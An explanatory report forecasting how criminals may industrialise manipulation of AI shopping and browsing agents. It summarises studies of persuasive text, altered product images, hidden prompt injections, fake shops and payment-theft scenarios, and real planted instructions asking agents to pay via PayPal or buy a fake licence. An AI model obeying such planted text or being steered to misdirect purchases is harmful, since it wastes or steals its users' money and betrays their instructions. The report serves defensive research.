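# Forecasting criminal markets that manipulate AI shopping and browsing agents

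## Shopping agents, online commissions and the stages of a criminal market

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches for, chooses or buys goods on a person's behalf. A browsing agent reads and operates websites for a person, whether or not it can pay. Both run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in response to text input. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer shopping agents to the public, and some can turn a typed request into a paid order.

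Anyone who can influence such an agent can influence where the money goes. Steering changes which product or seller an agent picks, without taking over its payment. Payment theft causes an agent to send money, or buy something, without its user's authorisation. Isolated cases of either would be a nuisance, but the larger worry is that criminals will turn them into a trade. To estimate how soon that could happen, forecasters can draw on the history of at least three similar frauds in online commerce: fake clicks on advertisements, stolen sales commissions and robot audiences for advertising.

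### One purchase, from request to delivery

Suppose a person asks an agent for a coffee machine under $220, delivered by Friday. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses, and reduces a purchase to searching, exchanging messages, proposing an order and paying. A purchase on the open web follows much the same steps, but the agent reads more before ordering, and the product has to be delivered. Other people write most of what the agent reads. People also earn money along the way, including affiliates, who collect a commission from a merchant for sales they refer.

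| Step | Who can earn money | Who writes the text the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The search engine or marketplace, from advertisers | The user; sellers and advertisers, through titles and listings |
| Reading pages | Publishers and review sites, from advertising and referral links | Sellers, reviewers, past customers, anyone who can post a comment |
| Choice | Nobody yet, though the choice settles who will | Everyone above, plus the seller's own agent if the two negotiate |
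| Checkout | The seller, banks, card networks and payment firms; an affiliate may earn credit for the sale | The shop, including its delivery options and offers of extras |
| Delivery | The carrier | The shop and the carrier, through confirmations and tracking messages |

Agents respond less than people do to online advertisements designed for human eyes, according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). This probably redirects sellers' efforts to influence purchases more than it reduces them. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a set of live figures on the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales from the fraud-prevention company Forter, advises shops to publish product data, prices and stock in a form agents can parse, because agents choose from what they can read. That gives sellers who used to pay for better pictures a reason to work on their text.

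A shopping agent can choose badly even when no attacker is involved. In the simulation by Bansal and colleagues, every model was severely biased towards the first proposal it received, which gave speed of response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The simulation used 2025 models and invented restaurants and contractors, so the size of the effect may differ in real shops.

Shopping agents check out in one of two ways. Some use the store's own pages as a shopper would, adding items to the basket and filling in forms. Others use a commerce protocol, an agreed format through which the store gives the agent access to its checkout. According to Forter, the share of agent orders placed through store pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September 2026 to 80% in the week of 23 November. The likely reason is Meta's new agent, Muse, which uses store pages and placed 53% of agent orders in the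 last week of November. Agents that use store pages read whatever text is on them, so the launch of Muse probably exposed a much larger share of purchases to planted text.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes how ChatGPT Wallet handles payment. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the selected card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what the user authorised. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one. The shop still handles delivery and returns. Its emails can also reach an agent such as Meta's Muse, which can read a user's email with permission, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

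### How text on a page can act as an instruction

Indirect prompt injection is text placed in content an AI reads, written so that the AI treats it as an instruction. The attacker never talks to the agent, but puts the text in a product description, a customer review or a part of the page that people do not see. A crude example would be a line in a review telling AI assistants that only this coffee machine is suitable. An agent may act on that line even though a human reader would not take it seriously.

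Older software can block this kind of trick. When a website looks up a customer's name in a database, the programmer can send the command and the name separately, and the database will never run the name as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the web page as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments it works on), and it produces its next step from the whole sequence. Developers add markers to show where the user's words end and the web page begins, and they train models to give the user's words more weight. Models then follow planted text less often, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in their design enforces, so an attacker can keep rewording the text until some version works.

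A developer also cannot train the agent to ignore every instruction on a page, because shop pages are full of legitimate ones, such as to pick a size before adding an item to the basket, enter a discount code or choose a delivery date. An agent that ignored these could not buy anything. On every page, the agent has to work out which instructions serve the user's purpose. Steering is even harder to guard against, because a false claim that a coffee machine won an award contains no instruction.

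### Three ways online marketing pays

Most of the marketing money in a purchase is paid in one of three ways. Advertisers can pay per view, usually at a price per thousand appearances of an ad on a screen, or per click. Merchants can pay per sale, giving an affiliate a percentage when a buyer it referred completes an order. All three methods pay automatically for events that a stranger can trigger or imitate, and each has led to its own kind of fraud.

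The amount paid for each view, click or sale explains much of how those frauds work. At illustrative rates of $5 per thousand views, $1 per click, and 5% commission on a $218 order, stealing $10,000 would take two million fake views, 10,000 fake clicks, or the credit for about 920 sales. Faking two million views requires automation, so fraudsters turned to botnets, large sets of infected devices under one operator's control. Click fraud, which means generating clicks with no real interest so that an advertiser pays for them, can start with a few people clicking by hand. The advertising industry calls both the false views and the false clicks invalid traffic.

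Sales are hard to fake because someone has to pay for the goods, so dishonest affiliates take credit for real ones. In cookie stuffing, an affiliate plants a tracking cookie in a person's browser without a real referral, then collects the commission on whatever that person later buys. This exploits attribution, the rule that decides who gets paid for a click or sale, which commonly favours the last link the buyer clicked.

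Steering an agent fits the pay-per-sale arrangement fairly well, because the sale is real, the parcel arrives, and the buyer may never have reason to complain. Payment theft doesn't depend on a marketing budget, but the thief has to find a cash-out, the step that turns the fraud into money they can keep. A buyer who sees a strange charge will also dispute it.

### Which agents can pay without asking

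Very few of the well-known products let an agent spend money unsupervised. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 and quickly moved away from it, according to *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (Inquisitr, 2026). Meta released Muse, which can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, in the United States on 8 September 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Muse must get the user's approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method.

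ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November, at first only for US subscribers to the Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) specifies a security check for every purchase. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) is therefore premature in describing the wallet as paying within limits the customer sets. OpenAI expects that users will in future delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

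Amazon comes closest to unattended buying. According to Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, a shopper on a product page tells the assistant to buy the item when it falls to a given price, confirms the details and ticks a box labelled "Auto Buy". The assistant can then place the order without the shopper's attention. According to EcomCrew's guide for sellers, *Amazon's Rufus Can Now Buy Things for You*, the order goes through on the shopper's default card within 30 minutes of the price reaching the target, and the shopper has 24 hours to cancel before the item ships. Each request covers one unit and stays active for up to six months. Amazon (2026) still offered the feature in mid-November, having renamed the assistant Alexa for Shopping in May. Because the shopper fixes the product and the price beforehand, an attacker has little left to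 influence.

Having a person confirm each purchase protects against payment theft much better than against steering. GeekRadar points out that the total can look plausible even when the shoes are the wrong size. Similarly, someone approving a $210 coffee machine cannot see the dozen others the agent passed over. A steered choice would also look like an ordinary mistake, because agents often choose badly anyway. Wahba reports that Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance, and that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

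In September 2026, a coalition of global banks warned that agents making purchases could expose card details and weaken payment security, according to *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026). The warning does not establish that thefts had taken place, and banks have an interest in who controls payment.

### How much agents buy

Published figures on AI shopping differ enormously, mostly because they measure different things. Forter separates visits, where a person clicks through from an AI assistant to a shop; influenced sales, where AI played any part; and agentic orders, where an agent handled everything from finding the product to paying.

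Agentic orders are the narrowest measure and by far the smallest. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts them at about one order in 6,150. *美国黑五消费* (25号观察, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the same sales, gives 0.4% of transactions, about 25 times Manic's share, and 0.2% of sales value. These last two figures are hard to reconcile with Forter's finding that agent orders averaged $218 and direct purchases $98. At those order sizes, 0.4% of transactions would account for nearly 0.9% of the value. The shares and the order sizes presumably come from different sets of shops, so the safest estimate is the looser one in *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026), under 1% of transactions.

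US shoppers spent $13.1 billion online on Black Friday. A 0.2% share of that is $26 million, and one order in 6,150, even at double the usual size, comes to about $5 million. These rough sums suggest that thieves could have reached fairly little agent-controlled money, even on the busiest shopping day of the year.

Agentic orders appear to be growing quickly, however. Forter recorded 197 times as many during the Thanksgiving-to-Cyber-Monday period as in the 2025 peak season, and a 16-fold rise over the 90 days to 29 November. The company sells fraud prevention and publishes multiples without the underlying counts, and a very small starting number can produce almost any multiple. Even so, a 16-fold rise in three months is unlikely to be noise, and the share may not stay under 1% for long.

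Many more people use AI to help them shop than to complete a purchase. Manic reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used it for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions. Adobe found that AI-generated visits to US retail sites over Black Friday and Cyber Monday rose 91% in a year, yet a Bain analysis in November found that AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. This small share is compatible with wide use if many people ask an assistant what to buy and then go to the shop themselves. In that case, the visit figures miss much of AI's influence.

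Forecasts should be considered separately. Before the season, Salesforce, which sells AI tools to retailers, projected that AI would drive $75.8 billion, or about 21%, of $357 billion in global spending over the week. That figure covers sales in which AI plays a part, and it gives almost no indication of how much money agents can spend.

### Five stages of industrialisation

Industrialisation here means the change from isolated abuse to a trade with tools for sale, specialised suppliers and repeatable income. To compare one fraud with another, a forecaster needs events that leave a date behind:

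1. A payable event exists at scale. Money moves automatically, and often, in response to something an outsider can trigger or influence.
2. Someone first abuses it for profit. A researcher's demonstration does not count.
3. Tools or services go on sale, so that a person who could not build the attack can buy it.
4. An operation appears with divided labour and large, repeatable income. At this point the fraud has industrialised.
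5. A structural defence arrives, or a court convicts. A structural defence changes how the payment works, where a filter only removes some of the bad events.

The sections below apply these stages to the three earlier frauds and to attacks on agents. Criminals do not announce their first success, so the earliest public record of stage two, three or four gives only the latest possible date for that stage. The stages can also occur out of order, for example if sellers adapt tools from an older fraud before anyone has made much money from the new one, and a fraud can survive for years after reaching stage five.

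By December 2026, shopping agents had reached the first stage for sales that follow an AI system's recommendation. These sales were plentiful, and a merchant or affiliate could already profit from biasing the recommendations. Agents were only approaching the first stage for payments made without a person checking, which were still rare.

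## How a seller or a criminal can influence an agent

People try to influence shopping agents for different reasons. A seller who steers an agent wants an extra sale and still intends to ship the goods. The owner of a fake shop wants payment for goods that do not exist, and a thief wants the agent to pay for something its user never requested. These aims matter to a forecaster because they largely determine what the attacker has to control and who will complain afterwards.

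| Attack | What the attacker gains | What the attacker must control | What the agent does wrong | Where it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive or false text | A sale that would have gone to someone else | The wording of a listing, review or web page | Takes an unsupported claim as a fact about the product | The model discounts sales talk, or never sees the listing |
| Altered image | The same | The product photo | Misreads the picture, or believes words printed on it | Ratings or legible text contradict the picture |
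| Hidden instruction | A sale, or any other action open to the agent | Any text the agent reads, even a comment | Obeys a stranger as if the user had spoken | The instruction has little to do with the user's task |
| Fake shop | The price of goods that never arrive | A website or seller account that can take payment | Assumes that the seller exists and has the stock | The marketplace or payment firm closes the account |
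| Payment theft | Money or goods the user never agreed to hand over | Text the agent reads before paying, and a way to receive the proceeds | Adds a purchase or pays the wrong party | The user checks the order, or the thief cannot cash out |

### Persuasive and false text

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means publishing content designed to make AI systems mention or recommend a product. Much of the text that sellers write for agents is honest, but GEO ranges from clearer specifications to fabrication. A seller can do it using only its own listing. If an agent relies on a false claim, its choice is sensible given the information it has, but that information is wrong.

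Bansal and colleagues tested the cruder tactics in their simulated market of restaurants and contractors. They used an honest description as the control and tried five manipulations: invented awards and certificates, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, and a mild and a strong prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune to all five. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also mostly resistant, although the strong injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were far more vulnerable. Prompt injection often led them to send every payment to the manipulative business, and fake credentials and fake popularity also worked on the two open models.

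By late 2025, boasting no longer worked well on the better models, at least on the first attempt. A seller who can test a text and rewrite it is more likely to succeed. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini rank ten candidates for each of 576 queries, drawn from Amazon product categories and general web topics. An attack program added text to one candidate, checked its new position, and rewrote the text up to five times. Some of the added texts were mock analyses whose reasoning led to the attacker's item, and the others were first-person reviews that disparaged named competitors.

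Without an attack, the chosen item was in the top three for 16.5% of queries. The mock analyses raised that to 47.0% and the reviews to 66.7%. One listing for a car hose rose from tenth place to first. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so a current agent would probably be harder to influence. The same experiments also show that the rewriting matters. When the attacker applied a standard GEO technique once, without checking the result, the item reached the top three for 7% to 9% of Amazon queries, compared with 7.1% without an attack.

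*SCI-Defense* is mainly a detector. A second model scores each listing on five persuasion techniques (appeals to authority, popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads to a verdict), and the platform moves suspicious listings to the bottom. It caught 89.6% of the mock analyses and 96.2% of the reviews, while wrongly flagging 1.2% of honest texts. It also blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted an item into the top three.

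The detector did well against texts that make an argument, but poorly against texts that simply claim the item suits every user and setting. It caught under 1% of those, and they improved the item's rank in 17.5% of cases. The attacker, ranker and detector all ran on the same model, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise.

The 1.2% false alarm rate would be a bigger problem on a real marketplace than it sounds. If 100 of 100,000 listings were manipulative, the detector would catch about 93 of them but also flag about 1,200 honest ones. A marketplace could hardly demote all the flagged sellers without human review.

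Newer buying agents can also fail badly when the false claims are plain and specific. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up a market of ten real data-collection tools, such as programs that fetch product details from Amazon. An AI agent wrote each tool's description solely to get it selected more often. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code on Claude Opus 5 and Codex on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they saw only the descriptions.

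Using the vendors' original descriptions, the buyers succeeded 89% of the time in choosing an Amazon tool that could answer their question. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the descriptions, the sellers copied one another and claimed data their tools did not return. The buyers' success rate fell to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. For most questions, they chose the first tool in the list. With each of the four other seller models, the buyers' final success rate was at most seven percentage points below their starting rate.

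A better model cannot detect a false specification without something to compare it with. Tang and colleagues withheld vendor names, prices and usage figures, so their buyers had less information than a shopper has on a marketplace with reviews and returns. Their result therefore applies most to new sellers and obscure products, where an agent has little besides the description.

Some attacks fall between persuasion and command. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, told a shopping agent to prefer cheap products, then planted text in search results and product pages to argue for quality instead, sometimes by claiming that the user's preferences had changed or by citing a purchasing policy. In one example, the user wanted a quick-drying T-shirt for under $70. The agent bought one for $13.71 when the shop contained no planted text, but chose one for $49.99 after reading the planted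 text, although the search results still showed the cheaper prices.

The shirt's price gap comes from a single example and is not an average. Across all the tests, this gradual drift succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen-3 in 92% of cases and against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 5%. Repeating the user's request at every step cut the success rate against GPT-5.1 from 74% to 31%, and a small program that screened incoming text for instructions cut it to 8%.

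### Altered images

Agents that work from screenshots also process product photos. An attacker can add false text to a photo, or change its pixels so that the model mistakes the product for a different object.

Words printed on a product photo can strongly influence an agent's choice. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment in which BrowserUse, an open-source browsing agent running on GPT-5, chose among three packs of Diet Pepsi in a test shop. The researchers added false promotional badges to the photo of the least popular pack and changed nothing else on the page. The agent then chose that pack in 23 of 30 runs (77%), up from 3 of 30 (10%).

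When the page also showed a low rating for the pack, the agent chose it in only 23% of runs. Most shops show ratings, so the 77% figure is a poor guide to how well a badge would work there. People can also read the badge, so a marketplace's moderators could spot it and remove it.

Changes to pixels are harder for people to notice. A vision model turns a picture into a list of numbers that represents what the picture shows. The attacker repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the pixels until those numbers resemble the ones for another picture. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested this on 200 pairs of products, one expensive and one cheap, in scenarios based on Amazon, eBay and Taobao. The phone-operating agent Mobile-Agent-v2 picked the expensive product in 4% of cases with clean images, 32% with a printed "Best Deal" label and 82% with the adjusted pixels. The attackers had full access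 to the agent's vision model, an early open one called Qwen-VL-Chat, and few criminals would have that access to a leading commercial model.

A seller or a criminal may not need to see how a model works to manipulate it. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) prepared images using public vision models, then tested them on commercial systems whose workings they could not see. They showed photos of a $50 watch and a $440 Casio to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All six recommended the Casio at first, but switched to the $50 watch after its photo was slightly altered to register as a Rolex. The method could also hurt a competitor's product. Most of the models stopped favoring an Apple Watch when its photo was altered to register as a toy made of candy, though a real saboteur would first need a way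 to replace the competitor's photo.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. They gave it a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch" after replacing one product photo with a picture of a candy watch, altered so that an AI model would identify it as an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than its competitors. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't provide a success rate, and Atlas did not buy anything.

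Legible text is the main obstacle to these attacks, because the models read it well. To disguise a medicine box, Zhang and colleagues had to allow changes four times as large as for ordinary photos, and a model's answer could still mention the name printed on the box. Longer answers can also reveal the attack, for example by praising a brand that is not in the picture. Shop pages show the brand and price beside each photo, which should help an agent detect an altered photo if it compares the photo with the text.

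*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer and found that altering a product photo worked best when the model already tended to choose that photo. One model, Kimi-VL, chose nearly every altered photo, whether or not it had tended to choose the original.

Training a model to distrust instructions does not protect it against altered pixels, because the altered image contains no instruction. The model mistakes one object for another and then assesses the wrong one as it normally would. Zhang and colleagues, who used basic techniques known to researchers for about ten years, do not expect a solution soon.

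### Hidden instructions

An attacker needs very little access to plant an instruction. In StakeBench, the test suite behind the Diet Pepsi experiment, Wang and colleagues placed hostile text only in reviews, ratings and product details, which an ordinary reviewer or seller could supply. They tested two agents, BrowserUse and NanoBrowser, each on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The planted instructions succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

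The agent software mattered as well as the model. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the success rate by 27 percentage points on NanoBrowser and by less than one point on BrowserUse. A model's safety score is therefore only a limited guide to the safety of a shopping product built on it.

Attacks aimed at the user succeeded about half the time, yet disrupted the user's own task in fewer than one run in five.

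Agents are much more likely to obey a hidden instruction that closely resembles the user's request, so these instructions are more useful to a dishonest seller than to a thief. Instructions promoting another product of the same kind worked in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser. Those promoting a product from a different category worked in about 30% of runs on both. Instructions to do something other than make a purchase worked in only 6% of runs on BrowserUse, but still worked in 28% on NanoBrowser.

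An agent can also notice when a review's text contradicts its star rating. When Wang and colleagues paired a hostile, negative review with a high star rating, the attack's success rate fell from 56% to 19% on GPT-5 but stayed at 86% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Detecting such contradictions offers little lasting protection, because the attacker controls both the review and the rating and can easily make them agree.

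Planting a series of texts can work better than planting a single command. Jiang and colleagues tested both, using the series to lead the agent towards the harmful action through harmless-looking steps. Against GPT-5.1, the single command succeeded 2% of the time and the series about 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both every time. The series is harder to carry out because the attacker has to place text at several points along the agent's route. In this test, the attacker could also watch the agent's reasoning and revise the text accordingly.

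### Fake shops

A fake shop can deceive an agent with ordinary pages, a plausible price and a working checkout, without using hidden text or altered pictures. The agent wrongly treats the seller as real and the goods as available, a mistake that people make too.

The closest experiment is *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which tested dishonest sellers on a simulated second-hand marketplace with 100 trading agents. When 20 of the agents had ordinary instructions, 15% of the deals they agreed as sellers ended with both sides confirming completion even though the item was missing or in worse condition than promised. When the same 20 were instructed to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33%, and to 55% for sellers running on GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, and most of the increase came from goods the sellers never had.

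Buying agents evidently confirmed many deals that they should have refused or disputed. Such mistakes are easier to make in the simulation than in real life. A simulated buyer can inspect an item at a meeting but not one that comes by post, and it can report a seller but can't request a refund or dispute a card payment. On the open web, refund requests and card disputes do much to shorten the time a fake shop can operate. The experiment also provides no evidence on whether an agent would recognise a counterfeit website.

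### Payment theft

In 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two ways a criminal might commit payment theft. Both involve the Universal Commerce Protocol, a format Google introduced that January for agents and shops to deal with each other.

In one scenario, an agent looking for discounts visits a thief's coupon site. Text planted there leads the agent to add a digital gift card, addressed to the thief, to the basket, and the shopper approves the total without noticing the card. In a second scenario, an agent handling a return reads text planted on a product page and triggers a refund for a product nobody has sent back, so the shop is the victim.

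Unit 42 devised these scenarios with the help of language models and did not test them on a shopping agent. Its parent company sells protection against such attacks. Each scenario depends on a weakness outside the model. The gift card trick works only if the checkout hides the individual items, whereas ChatGPT Wallet lists them before the user approves. The refund trick works only if the shop accepts an agent's claim and pays the refund without checking for a parcel. A badly built checkout might well have either weakness, but the shop can fix it without waiting for a more resistant model.

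Of all the goals that Wang and colleagues tested in StakeBench, getting an agent to disclose order or payment data had the lowest success rate. Together with the sharp drop on BrowserUse when an instruction strayed from the user's request, this indirectly suggests that payment theft succeeds less often than steering, even before the user looks at the order.

### Whether newer models do better

Jiang and colleagues tested six models with the same methods, so their figures are the easiest to compare. Each percentage is the share of attacks that succeeded.

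| Model | Gradual drift towards dearer products | Single planted command | Staged series of planted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92% | 82% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 63% | 80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 51% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, OpenAI nearly stopped single planted commands from working but made little progress against drift. Presumably the company trained its models to reject commands from web pages, and this training did not teach them to resist a sales argument. Gemini 3 Flash shows roughly the opposite pattern, so resistance to one kind of attack is evidently a weak predictor of resistance to another.

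By December 2026, developers had released successors to all of these models, as well as to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in StakeBench, GPT-4o mini in *SCI-Defense*, and the models that Bansal and colleagues used. The newest models used as buyers in any of the experiments were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models had followed those too.

Newer models probably do resist hidden commands better, since the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is too large to be an accident of the test. The other two methods show no similar trend. Altered images fooled models from early 2026, and false specifications fooled the buyers in *Toolflation*. A company that runs its shopping assistant on a small, cheap model may also bring back weaknesses that the leading models no longer have.

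### Why laboratory rates overstate success in the field

Most of these experiments put the hostile text where the agent is sure to look. Wang and colleagues found that the attack succeeded in 97% of runs when they started BrowserUse directly at the planted instruction, but in 71% when the agent had to find its own way from the shop's home page. The difference seems to come from runs in which the agent failed for ordinary reasons before it reached the text.

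Even the lower figure assumes that the agent will come across the hostile text while shopping. On the open web, the user has to want that kind of product, the attacker's page has to be among the few that the agent opens, and the user has to approve the order. Suppose the page comes up in 2% of relevant shopping trips, the attack works on 70% of the agents that read it, and users approve 90% of the resulting orders. The attacker would then succeed in about 1.3% of these trips, or one in 80. The 2% is a guess, and it could easily be lower for an unknown seller.

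A raw success rate also includes sales that the seller would have made anyway. For example, the agent chose the 15-pack of Diet Pepsi in 10% of runs with the original photo. Laboratory attackers may also know more than a criminal would, as in the staged attacks of *AgentLAB*, and commercial products may screen web pages before the model reads them.

Some conditions favour the real attacker. Zhang and colleagues note that anyone can test an altered image on their own account and publish only a version that works. Better agents will also get lost less often on the way to a hostile page, so Wang and colleagues regard the rates they measured as a lower bound for more capable agents that are just as easily influenced. A dishonest listing also stays online, where every agent shopping for that product may read it. If the listing diverted a sale on one visit in 80, it would divert 1,250 sales a month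 in a category that agents visit 100,000 times a month.

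## What has been seen on the open web up to the end of 2026

People were planting instructions for AI systems on real web pages about a year before ChatGPT could complete a purchase. Most of these instructions had nothing to do with shopping, and many of the people who wrote them were probably trying to protect their own websites. A smaller number of the instructions were meant to make an AI promote something, and a handful were meant to make an agent pay.

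### Planted instructions in a billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) carried out the largest measurement in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions, such as variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. That half contained 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They also used Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. Many of the 31,206 matches came from harmless pages, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted through the matches and confirmed 15,387 genuine instructions on 11,722 pages.

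The search found very few instructions for its size. Common Crawl alone contained 12,075, on about one page in 124,000, and all of those pages belonged to 285 hosts. An agent that opened pages at random would almost never find one. Shopping agents may find them more often, because they do not choose pages at random and Khodayari and colleagues found higher rates than usual on shopping sites, including some popular ones.

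The table shows the number of instructions and hosts for each of the aims that matter most here. Instructions with more than one aim appear in several rows.

| What the author wanted | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| To make the AI produce nonsense | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| To stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| To make a bot reveal that it is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
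| To promote content or a product | 1,040 | 35 |
| To have the page cited as a source | 542 | 2 |
| To get a positive review | 502 | 85 |
| To obtain secrets or the AI's own instructions | 13 | 10 |

None of the study's categories covers payments. The most common instruction is for the model to return random numbers instead of doing its job, presumably to disrupt scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. In the Common Crawl part of the sample, 81% of the instructions came from the site's own operator.

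The promotional instructions came from only 35 hosts, an average of about 30 instructions per host.

Many of the laboratory attacks on shopping agents rely on text that a reviewer or an outside seller could post. Such text was less common on the open web. Of the Common Crawl instructions, 220 (1.8%) came from comments and other user posts, and another 2,124 (17.6%) came from material such as job adverts and marketplace listings. A planted review is probably the cheapest way to reach a shopping agent, but few people seem to have been planting them in autumn 2025, at least with the usual wording.

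Most people who wrote these instructions reused other people's wording. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the instructions. A criminal toolkit would produce that kind of repetition, but so would a joke that web developers copy from one another. The researchers found no evidence of coordination.

The instructions also tend to stay up. The researchers looked for older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then. This figure doesn't measure how fast the practice was growing, because the sample excludes pages whose owners had removed the text before October 2025.

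Models rarely followed the instructions people had planted in web pages. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of these instructions and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received the page as plain text had the highest rate, 8%. Larger and commercial models followed the instruction 2.4% to 3.4% of the time in that format.

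When the format preserved the page's structure, the overall rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The structure probably helps because it shows that the text was hidden from human readers. However, the low rates partly reflect errors rather than resistance. In two of the three structured formats, the pages were often too long for the model, and between 20% and 26% of runs ended in an error.

A summary is also a much simpler task than a purchase, and the 100 instructions were a random sample of mostly crude ones. The 1.6% figure is a reasonable measure of how well copied text worked in 2025, but a poor guide to what a seller could achieve by testing and rewriting a text until it worked.

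### What a keyword search misses

A keyword search can only find wording that somebody thought to look for. For example, Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found tell the model to abandon its current task. That figure is partly a result of the method, since many of the search phrases were commands to abandon the task.

The search may have missed disguised wording and instructions in languages other than English. It could not read text inside images or on pages that require a login, which include most of social media. A site can also show its planted text only to AI visitors and give an archive's crawler a clean page. The researchers therefore treat their count as a lower bound.

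For shopping, the biggest omission is persuasion, such as an invented award or a false specification. These contain no command, so they would not match any of the phrases. The 1,040 promotional instructions are therefore a minimum for one crude kind of steering, and the total amount of steering could be far larger.

Google scanned several editions of the same archive and published the results in April 2026. It also began with a phrase search, then had its Gemini model judge the intent of each suspicious text, and finished with human review. The number of malicious instructions rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

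This increase is hard to interpret because Google did not publish the underlying counts. A rise from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32%. The examples that Google labels malicious involve stealing data or destroying files. Google puts attempts to promote a business under a separate heading, search engine optimisation, so the 32% probably does not measure steering.

Google's researchers found mostly pranks and experiments by individual website owners. They saw no significant number of advanced attacks, even though academics had already published methods that criminals could copy. One promotional text was more elaborate, and an automated marketing program had apparently generated and inserted it into the page. If so, somebody was already building this kind of steering into software for businesses.

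### Scams that ask an agent to pay

Security companies have found a few sites that try to take money from agents. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes twelve cases of planted instructions. Four were attempts to make an agent pay for a subscription, make a donation, buy a $45 pair of running shoes or transfer $5,000 through PayPal.

These cases are the most alarming in a mixed collection. The most common aim in Unit 42's data, at 28.6%, was to make an AI produce irrelevant output. Another of the twelve sites contained text telling AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

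Another scam in the same report targeted an AI that reviews advertisements. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments, and it contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Whoever made it clearly had a fraudulent product to sell and put a lot of effort into the page. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a real ad-checking system.

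In April 2026, Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Two of the ten examples aimed at payments. One comes from the same PayPal site that Unit 42 had found, and the other asks for a donation through a payment link. Others look more like jokes, such as a request for a poem about corn.

Sewani argues that the PayPal text was ready for immediate use because it gives the exact amount, the link and the steps to follow. That is possible, but a serious thief would probably ask for less than $5,000, since a payment of that size is likely to exceed a spending limit or attract the account holder's attention.

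*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a site the company found posing as software documentation. Planted text told AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence by card or in cryptocurrency. The site then produced a fake licence key. An agent in the middle of a coding task might treat this as a routine expense, and its user might not question a $3 charge.

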